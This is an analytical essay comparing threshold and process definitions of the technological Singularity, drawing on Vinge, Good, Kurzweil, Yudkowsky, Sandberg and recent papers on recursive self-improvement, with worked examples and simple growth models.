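# Defining the Singularity as a process or as a threshold, and which cases each definition counts

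## What "the Singularity" has meant since the 1950s

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a hypothetical upheaval in which technology produces intelligence greater than any human's, or in which technological change becomes so fast that human life can no longer continue in its familiar form. Some writers use the word for the moment when the first mind smarter than humans comes into existence. Others use it for a process in which intelligence keeps improving itself, and still others for something that is neither. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every event of the next century and still disagree about whether the Singularity had occurred.

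### The texts behind the word

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote a memoir of him, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by running off to infinity.) People usually credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam's sentence gives only the subject of the conversation, so either man may have chosen the word. The sentence describes a process, accelerating technology, that leads up to a moment. It uses "singularity" for the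 moment and doesn't mention minds smarter than human ones.

That idea came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Danaylov (2012) points out in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* that Good never used the word "singularity". Good's explosion is a process triggered by what people now call a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. A machine slightly cleverer than a good engineer would not qualify, and neither would people with improved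 brains, because the definition covers only machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who wrote science fiction, joined the word to the idea. He first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put it into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the key passage, in which Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then have reached a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge's definition treats the singularity as a moment, marked by the arrival of a new kind of mind. His complaint was partly professional, because a novelist who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

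Vinge's longer essay of ten years later, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), did most to spread the term, but it is harder to classify because it supports reading the Singularity as either a threshold or a process. Vinge called the Singularity an "event" and a "point", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which treats it as a moment. But he also described a runaway that would follow, in which greater-than-human minds would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. He applied the word "essence" to the superhuman intelligence in one place and to the runaway in another.

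It also widened the range of causes. Vinge listed four: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He gave the name intelligence amplification to the work on networks and interfaces, and thought it probably an easier road than building a mind from nothing. (The term now covers any means of raising the intelligence of existing people, drugs and implants included.)

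Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor, made the word famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but he used it in a different sense. In the passage that Danaylov quotes, the Singularity is "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, from business models to death. Kurzweil dated it to 2045, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, each stage of technology supplies the methods for the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes cheaper, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of growth rises too.

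The start of such a period is hard to date. Curves of this kind are smooth, so somebody has to judge when change has become rapid enough. More importantly, Kurzweil's definition doesn't mention intelligence. Superhuman AI is a large part of the future he expects, but the definition would also fit a world that other inventions had transformed just as fast.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007, people were mixing these meanings in ordinary discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought this was doing harm, tried to separate them. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

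- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, from which a forecaster can read off when AI and other inventions will arrive. Kurzweil is the chief advocate.
- **Event horizon.** Here the core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far, and that the future will then differ in kind from the past. On the strong claim that future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky puts Vinge here.
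- **Intelligence explosion.** The core claim is that minds smarter than the smartest humans could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter again. The strong claim adds a number: each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. The advocates are Good and Yudkowsky himself.

According to Yudkowsky, the core claims of the three schools support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. The second school rules out such forecasts, and the third holds that progress should speed up sharply once the new minds are doing the work.

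The threshold, the first mind above human level, is a premise in two of Yudkowsky's three schools but not a school of its own. In the event horizon school it makes the future strange, and in the intelligence explosion school it completes the feedback loop in which intelligence improves itself. Sorting uses of "the Singularity" by these schools therefore often groups people who mean the moment with people who mean the process.

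(The name of the second school has also misled people about Vinge. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an online draft of questions and answers about AI, objected that Vinge's 1993 essay never mentions black holes or event horizons, and wondered where the analogy came from. The black hole is in the 1983 *Omni* piece. Another commenter added that physics works perfectly well at an event horizon and fails only at or near the singularity inside.)

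### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compiled a longer list in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). He counted nine meanings in the literature and complained that the number was "unfortunately large". He also noticed confusion about whether the Singularity was a point in time, a unique event in history, a process, or a long trend. The table labels a meaning "threshold" only if it defines the Singularity as the arrival of an intelligence above human level, and "process" only if it defines it as an intelligence improving itself. It labels the rest "neither".

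| Meaning | What the word refers to | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with the economy and society following | Neither (a process, but in technology at large) |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Neither (a feedback loop, but in tools) |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and become smarter still | Process |
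| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Threshold |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge | Neither |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Neither |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis | Neither |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Neither (a moment, but on a growth curve) |
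| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in a finite time | Neither |

Only two of the nine meet the strict rule. A looser rule could also include the first two rows, since they, like the intelligence explosion, describe something that speeds its own growth. But then steam engines that help to make better steam engines would come close to counting as a Singularity. Phase transition is a borderline case in the other direction, because Sandberg's examples include both artificial intelligences succeeding humanity, which would certainly involve a threshold, and a new level of social organisation, which need not.

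Sandberg reduced the nine to three main groups, a grouping he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 1998. The third group, "intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence", combines the process and the threshold. But one of Sandberg's own models reaches the threshold without any self-improvement. Suppose that human intelligence stays at a constant level *X* while machine intelligence grows linearly, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. The machines pass humans at time *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b*, without any acceleration or feedback. The crossing may still look sudden to observers, because people are bad at telling one far-below-human level from another and notice progress only when it enters the narrow human range.

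Critics sometimes dismiss the whole subject because of the last row of the table. Suppose knowledge *X* grows at the rate *gX*^φ. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and knowledge is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, the equation gives infinite knowledge at a finite date; with φ = 2 and a starting value of *X*₀, the date is 1/(*gX*₀). This is a true mathematical singularity, and nothing physical can reach it. Sandberg says that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, and that the word "singularity" has led many to assume wrongly that every version of the Singularity requires it. A model that gives infinite knowledge at a finite date may still describe growth accurately for some time before that date.

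### Why unpredictability is a third kind of definition

The event horizon definition places the Singularity at the point beyond which people with our present knowledge cannot predict what comes next. It resembles the threshold definition because the arrival of superhuman intelligence may make the future unpredictable, but in Sandberg's wording rapid change may also do so.

A threshold definition depends on which minds exist, and a process definition depends on what those minds are doing to themselves. A definition based on a prediction horizon depends on who is predicting, what they want to predict, and how far ahead. The same year could lie beyond the horizon for a novelist and well within it for an astronomer working out eclipses. Prediction also fails by degrees. One commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* observed that we already have trouble modelling the future, and that today's world is probably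 rather unlike what experts expected 25 years earlier.

So the unpredictability definition gives different verdicts from both of the others. It can be satisfied without any superhuman mind, as in Ulam's report, where the cause is ordinary technical progress. It can also fail even when superhuman minds exist and are improving themselves. Some participants in a 1998 debate on Vinge's idea thought it would fail, at least in part. One message in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) granted that we may be like ants to such minds, but replied that ants successfully predict some of what humans do. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. He argued that to know where it would move, one would have to play at its level. That is true, but a weak player who cannot guess any of its moves can still predict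 with great confidence that he will lose.

Vinge himself seems to have treated unpredictability as a consequence of the Singularity and the reason for its name, but not as its definition. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* (archived by Elon University), he said that he called it a singularity because things are completely unknowable beyond that point. Asked in 2001 how his notion differed from von Neumann's, he said that both involved unknowability, and that for him its fundamental cause was technology creating something smarter than human.

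### Who adopted which wording

In the 1990s much of the discussion took place among the extropians, a circle of technological optimists with a busy email list. The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate there, published as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September. Some participants argued about timing, which makes sense only if the Singularity can be dated.

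The extropians' own list of frequently asked questions, however, had defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. In Sandberg's equation for growth under a ceiling, knowledge *X* grows at the rate *rX*(*K* − *X*), where *K* is everything there is to know, so growth is fastest when *X* = *K*/2. If knowledge grows this way, the extropian definition puts the Singularity at the point when half of what is knowable is known. By the same definition, a civilisation of ordinary humans would have a Singularity as long as its progress eventually slowed.

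The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a one-line definition on its website, which Sandberg quotes in a footnote: "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence." This could cover an AI, a person with a brain implant or an engineered embryo, and it does not specify speed, predictability or what the new mind would do next. Sandberg filed the definition under "emergence of superintelligence", a stricter category, since superintelligence implies a mind far smarter than humans and the Institute required only a smarter one.

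Michael Anissimov, who also worked at the institute, wanted to keep the concept separate from general futurism. He insisted on greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and ruled out life extension, nanotechnology and flying cars. The institute's one-line definition doesn't require acceleration, so a superhuman mind that did nothing to speed up progress would meet it but not Anissimov's.

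From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. The title could be used without defining the term, so it could cover a talk on exponential trends as easily as a talk on superhuman AI. The discussion site LessWrong describes the resulting range of meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and says that its own interest is mainly in the intelligence explosion. It adds that humans with computer-augmented or genetically altered brains might set one off, which brings people back into a process that Good had described in terms of machines.

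Journalists also redefined the term. In a 2011 sentence that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites, the *New Yorker* reported that what Kurzweil calls the Singularity is the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind, if not stronger. Kurzweil's book had defined the Singularity as a period and set no such test. The magazine attributed a threshold definition to him, and its threshold was low because AI only had to match humankind.

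### What a definition does

A definition determines which cases count, and people can test it by checking cases they already feel sure about. Defining a bird as an animal that flies, for example, wrongly includes bats and excludes penguins. There is no undisputed Singularity to check a definition against, so the test cases have to be imaginary, and any verdict on them is only as strong as the reasons given for it.

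Several of the wordings above are easy to fault in this way. Good's trigger is too narrow for anyone who thinks that a surgically enhanced genius could start the same explosion. Kurzweil's period is too wide for Vinge, who thought that rapid progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches". The institute's one-line definition may also be too wide. Vinge remarked in his 1993 essay that a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If the pair counts as one intelligence, and human level means the best score of an unaided person, then by this definition the Singularity had already happened when the essay came out. Vinge did not draw that conclusion, and presumably nobody wants to, but avoiding it requires a more careful definition.

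Yudkowsky also objected to definitions that come with no further claims. He asked what made the extropians' inflexion point an interesting moment in history, apart from its definition, and what followed from it, since a thesis needs premises and a conclusion. The objection is fair, but this fault is separate from being too wide or too narrow. A definition can pick out exactly the right cases and leave every interesting claim about them still to be argued. That has some advantage, because people who disagree about what will happen can then at least use the same word.

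Two definitions have the best claim to the word. Under the **threshold definition**, the Singularity is the moment when technology first produces an intelligence above human level. Under the **process definition**, it is a continuing process in which an intelligence uses its gains in intelligence to make further gains.

The process can be under way before the threshold is crossed. For example, a researcher of ordinary ability might enhance her own mind, use what she gained to design the next enhancement, and continue for years while many people are still smarter than she is. The threshold can also be crossed without the process, as it would be if genetic engineers made a child smarter than anyone alive and she grew up with no interest in improving her own mind or building another.

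## The threshold definition: the first intelligence above human level

Two people could accept the threshold definition and still date the Singularity decades apart, because it leaves four blanks that they might fill in differently:

> The Singularity is the moment when (*some means*) first produces an intelligence that exceeds (*some humans*) in (*some abilities*) by (*some margin*).

"Human level" could mean the level of the median adult, the best specialist in each field, or the whole scientific community working together. The abilities compared could be those measured by ten written tests, or everything a mind can do. Any margin above human level might be enough, or the margin might have to be huge. The definition could count intelligence produced by any technology, or only by computers.

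The humans in the comparison also have to be unenhanced. If a drug made everybody much cleverer overnight, nobody would stand out among their equally improved neighbours, but nearly everybody would be above the previous day's human level.

### How Vinge filled the blanks

Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, is most definite that technology must create the new intelligence, though any of his four routes, from computers to biology, would count. Among the projects he listed for amplifying human intelligence, he thought the Internet was moving fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. So an intelligence could cross Vinge's threshold without being a single machine or person, and without anyone having set out to build it.

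Vinge didn't specify which humans an intelligence must surpass, or at which abilities. His example of a PhD with a good workstation shows why this matters, since the pair would be superhuman at written tests but fairly ordinary at much else.

Vinge's phrase "greater than human" covers even the smallest difference. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time. Whether weak superhumanity crosses the threshold depends on the test. A human-equivalent mind running a thousand times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. It would perform far above human level on a timed exam but only at human level on an untimed one.

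Vinge's clearest statement in favour of the threshold is that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He wrote this to separate his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress. In a different passage, he called the intellectual runaway the essence. There he imagined a future without a Singularity, in which hardware stops improving, nothing ever "wakes up", and so no runaway begins. The two passages are compatible if superhuman minds set off the runaway, as Vinge believed, but then the runaway is an effect of those minds. He treated it as one when he gave dates for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he called the "event", and then asked what its consequences would be. The threshold reading therefore fits his wording somewhat better, though some of it also supports the process reading.

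### Narrower and stricter versions

Many later definitions allow fewer means of reaching superhuman intelligence. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses "weak singularity", a term unrelated to Vinge's "weak superhumanity", for the case in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. This is the threshold definition restricted to machines, and it leaves the other details about as open as Vinge did. A person with a brain implant who could outthink everyone alive would not count. *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020), a collection of essays by advocates and sceptics, also defines the Singularity in terms of computers alone.

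Kendiukhov saw that people who measure intelligence differently will disagree about when the weak singularity has happened. He therefore defined a "strong singularity", in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. Such an intelligence would pass any human-level threshold anyone could propose, so the exact threshold no longer matters. This definition applies the infinite progress in Sandberg's list to machines, so although it is exact, nothing will ever literally satisfy it. Kendiukhov accepts this and uses infinity as an idealisation of an abrupt change.

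Other writers require broader abilities or a larger margin over humans. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires AIs that are "comprehensively" more intelligent than humans. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reads Good's definition as requiring more than a machine that can do anything a person can, even an expert. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a widespread expectation of systems "far more capable than even the most capable humans" at virtually every cognitive task. Such systems would be superintelligent, and a mind could be above human level for years without becoming superintelligent.

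### Ten abilities and three systems

Suppose a researcher tests three systems on ten abilities, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses, writing fiction and negotiating contracts. System A beats the median adult in all ten but the best specialist in none. System B beats the best specialist in seven and falls below the median adult in the other three. System C beats the best specialist in all ten, but the scientific community, with its division of labour and its libraries, can still outdo it.

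| Is the system above human level? | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If it must beat the median adult in all ten | Yes | No | Yes |
| If it must beat the best specialist in most | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it must beat the best specialist in all ten | No | No | Yes |
| If it must beat the whole scientific community | No | No | No |

As the first two rows show, A meets the median standard but not the specialist-in-most standard, and B does the reverse, so one can't rank the four standards from easy to hard. The median standard would date the Singularity earlier if engineers built A first, and the specialist-in-most standard would if they built B first.

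The median standard is too weak. Half of all adults are above the median in any one ability. Even if the ten abilities were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten, which is more than five million people. The true number would be larger, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. System A might be enormously useful, especially since its owners could copy it, but minds at its level are already common. If any technology counts as the means, the standard also implies that the Singularity happened decades ago. Iodine tablets prevent a common cause of intellectual disability, and some of the children who took them must have grown up to be above the median in all ten abilities.

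Whether an intelligence meets the "most" standard depends on how one divides the list of abilities. If a critic splits each of B's three weak abilities into three, B beats the specialists in only seven out of sixteen and is no longer above human level. People do use standards of this sort. Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* ("Musk and Altman") quotes a post in which Elon Musk wrote that AI is already superhuman in many areas and that we are in the singularity.

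Averaging over the abilities is no safer. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019), which tries to measure how close the Singularity is, lists nine abilities and initially gives machines a 50% chance in each. It then raises these figures for AI successes such as those at chess, Go and poker, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The nine final figures average 83%. Six are above 92%, but taking the initiative and overcoming apparent contradictions are still at 50%, and resolving ambiguous language is at 60%. If we read the nine figures as independent chances of mastering each ability, the chance of mastering all nine is only about 14%. The inputs are also questionable. For instance, Deep Blue's victory at chess raised the figure for "search for purposes" from 50% to 75%.

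Beating the best specialist in each of the ten seems the most defensible standard for a single mind. It compares one system with up to ten different people, and probably no human has ever met it, so System C would be something new. However, a system that lacks a single ability fails the standard. Logan and Braga hold that human intelligence includes curiosity, intuition, emotion, wisdom and humour, which they regard as unique to humans. If these are unique by definition, no machine can cross the threshold, although an enhanced person, who would have them all, still could. Phrases like "virtually every task" avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide how many exceptions to allow.

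The community standard is the most demanding of the four. It has some justification, because communities produce most scientific progress and one System C might not speed it up by much. But the standard compares a single system with millions of people, and ten thousand copies of C working together might well meet it. It also treats a community as an intelligence, so one could argue that institutions crossed the single-person threshold long ago.

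### What speaks for the definition

Vinge could give dates for the Singularity because he defined it as an event. His forecast runs through the end of 2030 and can be tested, although people will first have to settle details he left open.

The definition also depends only on the level of intelligence reached, not on how it was reached. It would be odd to count a given level when engineers reach it in silicon but not when surgeons reach it with an implant. The two cases count alike under Vinge's version and the Singularity Institute's, but not under Kendiukhov's weak singularity. Anyone who adopts the broad version has to accept every case it includes, even a child engineered to have above-human intelligence who grows up to take no interest in science.

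The definition also excludes predictions about what happens afterward. Two people can mean the same event by "the Singularity" even if one expects a superhuman mind to transform the world within a week and the other expects it to spend years waiting for experiments to finish.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

"Above human level" suggests a single scale of intelligence, and some critics deny that there is one. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that AI vastly exceeds humans at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". They add that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs, which AI lacks.

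This is a good objection to calling System B above human level. B wins in seven abilities and loses in three, and nobody can judge the overall result without deciding how much each ability counts. But if System C is better than every human at every ability on the list, it comes out ahead under any weighting, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any scoring system. So a system can be clearly above human level even without a single scale. Riemer and Peter's description of today's AI fits something like B.

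But the reply works only for a fixed list. Critics can always propose an eleventh ability, and the longer the list, the less likely any system is to lead on every item. If the list includes having needs of one's own, a machine might never lead on all of it. Defenders could answer that having needs is not an ability, since hunger doesn't help anyone prove a theorem. That seems right to the extent that intelligence is about what a mind can do, but Riemer and Peter would presumably reject separating intelligence from life in this way.

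Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, raise a different problem. They allow, for the sake of argument, that a single score *S*(*t*) could measure how well a system solves problems at time *t*. But they think that intelligence is the rate at which the system learns to solve them, *S*′(*t*), and a system can be high on one measure and low on the other. They distinguish four types:

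- A system of the first type has a fixed score, so its learning rate is zero. Traditional software belongs here.
- The second type keeps improving, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. They put most machine learning algorithms in this group.
- In the third type the score rises at a constant rate without limit, which is what they hope to achieve with their own AI.
- The fourth type has a score and a learning rate that both grow exponentially. They doubt that anyone could build it.

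Suppose a program's problem-solving score is fixed at 1,000, while a child's starts at 100 and rises by 20 points a year. The program will be better at solving problems for the next 45 years, although the child is better at learning from the first day. Wang and colleagues argue that intelligence tests for humans can ignore this difference because people start life with roughly similar abilities, so whoever scores higher at a given age must have learned faster. The same inference doesn't work for machines, which can start at any level of ability.

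The threshold definition therefore gives an answer only if its user specifies whether "intelligence" means the score or the rate. Wang and colleagues expect that AI can surpass humans in total problem-solving score, though not on every task, and that its learning mechanism will be at about the same level as the human one. A threshold Singularity could then happen if intelligence means the score, but not if it means the rate. They conclude that no Singularity will occur, but the Singularity they reject also includes a future beyond human comprehension, which the threshold definition doesn't require.

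They also find no solid evidence that intelligence, as they understand it, has many levels above the human one. People often argue for such levels by analogy with the levels below us, and the analogy could easily fail. But this only casts doubt on whether anything will ever satisfy the definition, which can be clear even if nothing does.

### Measuring a mind that is smarter than its judges

Even if some minds are above others, humans may struggle to recognise one above their own. An exam tells us little more once candidates get full marks, and an examiner can't set harder questions if nobody knows how to check the answers. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

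The AI theorist Marcus Hutter discussed a related difficulty in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He considered a society of minds running on ever faster computers. Its members would notice little change among themselves because their thinking would speed up along with everything around them, while slow observers outside would soon be unable to follow events. If we measure intelligence only relative to other minds, neither group could tell how far the society's intelligence had risen, because the members would have nothing to compare themselves against and the outsiders could not understand what they were doing.

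Part of the answer is that checking is often easier than doing. A referee who plays chess badly can still see who won, and a simple program can verify a formal proof that no mathematician would have found. Contests also allow relative measurement. In the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and this can be predicted without knowing how much "chess intelligence" either has. Relative measurement is enough for a bare threshold, which depends only on which mind is ahead. Hutter's insiders could detect their rise if they had kept the old tests and the scores of unenhanced humans.

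But some abilities have no independent test. If a system proposes a new constitution, or a strategy that will take forty years to work, the judges may be unable to tell whether the proposal is brilliant or merely persuasive. The objection also still mostly applies to definitions that require a large margin, like Good's, because judges who can tell that a mind is more intelligent than theirs may have no idea by how much.

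### Where to draw the line

Abilities grow by degrees, so any exact date for passing human level seems arbitrary. This is a different problem from failing to notice the moment, which Nick Bostrom raised in an interview reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* He said that it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed into the singularity, and compared it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller glides over the event horizon and everything still seems the same. An event horizon has a definite position even if the traveller doesn't notice it, but "above human level" may have no definite starting point.

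Many useful concepts have inexact boundaries, and often the only consequence is that the date of crossing is approximate. The faster abilities grow, the narrower the range of possible dates. If the plausible thresholds run from *L*₁ to *L*₂ and ability grows exponentially at the rate *r* per year, the crossing takes ln(*L*₂/*L*₁)/*r* years.

Kendiukhov uses processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a crude stand-in for machine intelligence, and finds that a tenfold error about where human level lies shifts the date of the crossing by less than five years. But the estimates he cites for the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a factor of more than 300 billion. By the same arithmetic, that range makes the date uncertain by about 57 years. With that much uncertainty, one could still argue about whether the Singularity will come this century, but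 not about whether it has already happened.

Vagueness also causes trouble for the word "first". If three laboratories finish slightly different systems in one year, all of them near the line, there may be no fact about which was the first intelligence above human level, even if everyone agrees that there were none at the start of the year and several by the end. People could still say roughly when the human era ended, but they might not be able to name the machine that crossed the line first.

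All of this assumes that abilities will rise beyond the vague region. Wang and colleagues suspect that they won't. They compare the measurement of intelligence to degrees of membership in a fuzzy concept, with an upper bound not much higher than the human level. If abilities levelled off near that bound, systems might stay in the vague region permanently, and the threshold definition could not be used to date the Singularity even approximately.

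## The process definition: continuing self-improvement

Under the process definition, no mind has to reach any particular level. An intelligence far below the human level could qualify if it were using its gains in intelligence to make more of them, and one far above it might not. The definition has four blanks of its own:

> The Singularity is a continuing process in which (*some self*) uses its gains in (*some abilities*) to make further gains, for (*some number of rounds*) and at (*some speed*).

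In "continuing self-improvement", the self could be a single mind, a lineage in which each system helps to build the next, or a whole civilisation. The improvement could cover everything a mind can do, or only its ability to write faster software. Two rounds of improvement might be enough to count as continuing, or the process might need to have no foreseeable end, and each round could take a week or a century.

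Some writers use a different name for this process. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and a singularity is "the hypothesized end state". If self-improvement ran for thirty years and then stalled before reaching that end state, there would have been no singularity in the paper's sense, but under the process definition there would have been one that lasted thirty years.

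### Plain and recursive self-improvement

A system can improve itself many times without getting better at improving itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, separates the two abilities by classifying software into three types. Programs of the first type modify themselves without improving, such as viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection. Programs of the second type improve their performance while their basic algorithm stays the same, and their returns diminish after they find the easy gains. Programs of the third type improve themselves recursively, which requires that the system "gets better at getting better".

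Yampolskiy's example of a process that fizzles out is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If a programmer applies it to its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The faster compiler finishes sooner but has no new methods for speeding up programs, so it soon has nothing left to change. Yampolskiy also doesn't count a system that buys more memory of the kind it already has. It would have to engineer a faster kind.

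Several papers from 2026 use much the same criterion. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the criterion is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three cases, which a chatbot can illustrate. If the chatbot corrects an answer and then forgets the correction, the improvement is local. If it stores the correction for later conversations, it has adapted persistently. Recursive development starts only when it changes the procedures by which it generates, tests or accepts later corrections.

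A changed procedure may be worse than the old one, so the results need to be compared. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, proposes two tests for an "improver", a system that studies failures and writes procedures from which other systems learn. In the first, the improver uses what it retained from earlier repairs, and its procedures for new failures must teach better than those of its earlier version. In the second, the improver revises itself. The revised version must beat both the version it came from and a revision which that same version proposes from the same new data with its acquired knowledge frozen. Without the comparison to the frozen case, the gain might come entirely from the new data. A human designer who gets better at tuning the system doesn't help it pass either test.

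In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind (2026) measures self-improvement by the work required. He says a system shows "positive recursive gain" when it helps build a successor that would need less work than the system itself would to make a further improvement of similar size, or could make a bigger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement is then a chain of systems in which every link shows such a gain. He judges each improvement relative to the system that made it, because reaching a fixed level of performance can become easier even when improving on the current level does not.

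One of his own examples passes this test but is plainly not the Singularity. A program searches an unordered catalogue for a word, dividing the entries into groups as it goes and saving the groups. Later searches use and extend this index, so for a suitable series of requests, each search takes less work than the one before. The process is recursive, but it improves only the program's ability to find words in that catalogue.

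Using the process definition therefore requires specifying which abilities must improve, and the natural answer is general intelligence. Yampolskiy points out that a general-purpose system may improve in one area while declining in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better. The process definition thus requires weighing abilities against each other, as the threshold definition does, but it doesn't require choosing which humans to compare the system with.

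### What counts as the self

A program that rewrites itself a few times may keep little of its original code. Yampolskiy asks what "self" then refers to, and suggests speaking instead of recursive *source-code* improvement, in which each system tries to create a different and better one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly treats the "self" as purely structural, meaning only that the process refers back to itself. On either view, the improvement happens across a lineage of systems, and no single mind has to survive from start to finish.

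The members of a lineage may also be very different from one another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure could together carry out recursive improvement, without any one AI rewriting itself. They count the process as recursive as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. *From AGI to ASI* lists three routes to improvement: better code and designs, better data, and a better division of labour among many agents. Along the third route, the group could improve even if none of its members became smarter, as a firm can by reorganising.

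Whether a case counts as self-improvement can depend on what the "self" includes. Suppose that engineers use an AI coding assistant to build a better assistant every year. Most of the improvement comes from outside the assistant, but the laboratory, which includes the engineers, is improving itself. Yampolskiy leans towards the narrower definition of the self. He describes human scientists who build better AI with ever better tools as a limited version of "indirect" recursive improvement, but adds that while the scientists remain unenhanced, "we can't really talk about self-improvement". Sunehag includes both researchers and AI agents in the system and counts their work separately.

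Sunehag also counts an earlier system as part of the lineage only if changing some part of it would change how its successor gets made. This test is easy to pass. An AI that only sorted error messages for the project building its successor would probably pass it, so the definition excludes cases mainly through his other requirement, that the successor be better at making improvements.

The phrase "further gains" implies at least two rounds, one to make a gain and another to use it. Yampolskiy treats a system capable of a single fundamental improvement as the trivial case, and leaves open whether any system could make infinitely many. Sunehag's way of counting limits the number of rounds in a series in which an improvement of the same size takes fewer steps each time. If the improvement takes 1,000 steps at first and every round saves at least one, there can be at most 999 such rounds. A longer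 series requires larger improvements or more information from outside.

### How fast the process could run

A simple model shows how much the fourth blank, speed, leaves open. Let *I* be the intelligence of the self, on a scale that starts at 1, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*p*.

This is the equation Sandberg used for knowledge, with knowledge replaced by intelligence. The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. On the right, *c* sets the starting rate, here 0.1 a year, and *p* sets the strength of the feedback. If *p* is 0, then *I*^*p* is always 1, and intelligence rises by 0.1 every year however high it already is, as it would if the improver never changed. If *p* is greater than 0, the system improves itself faster as it becomes more intelligent.

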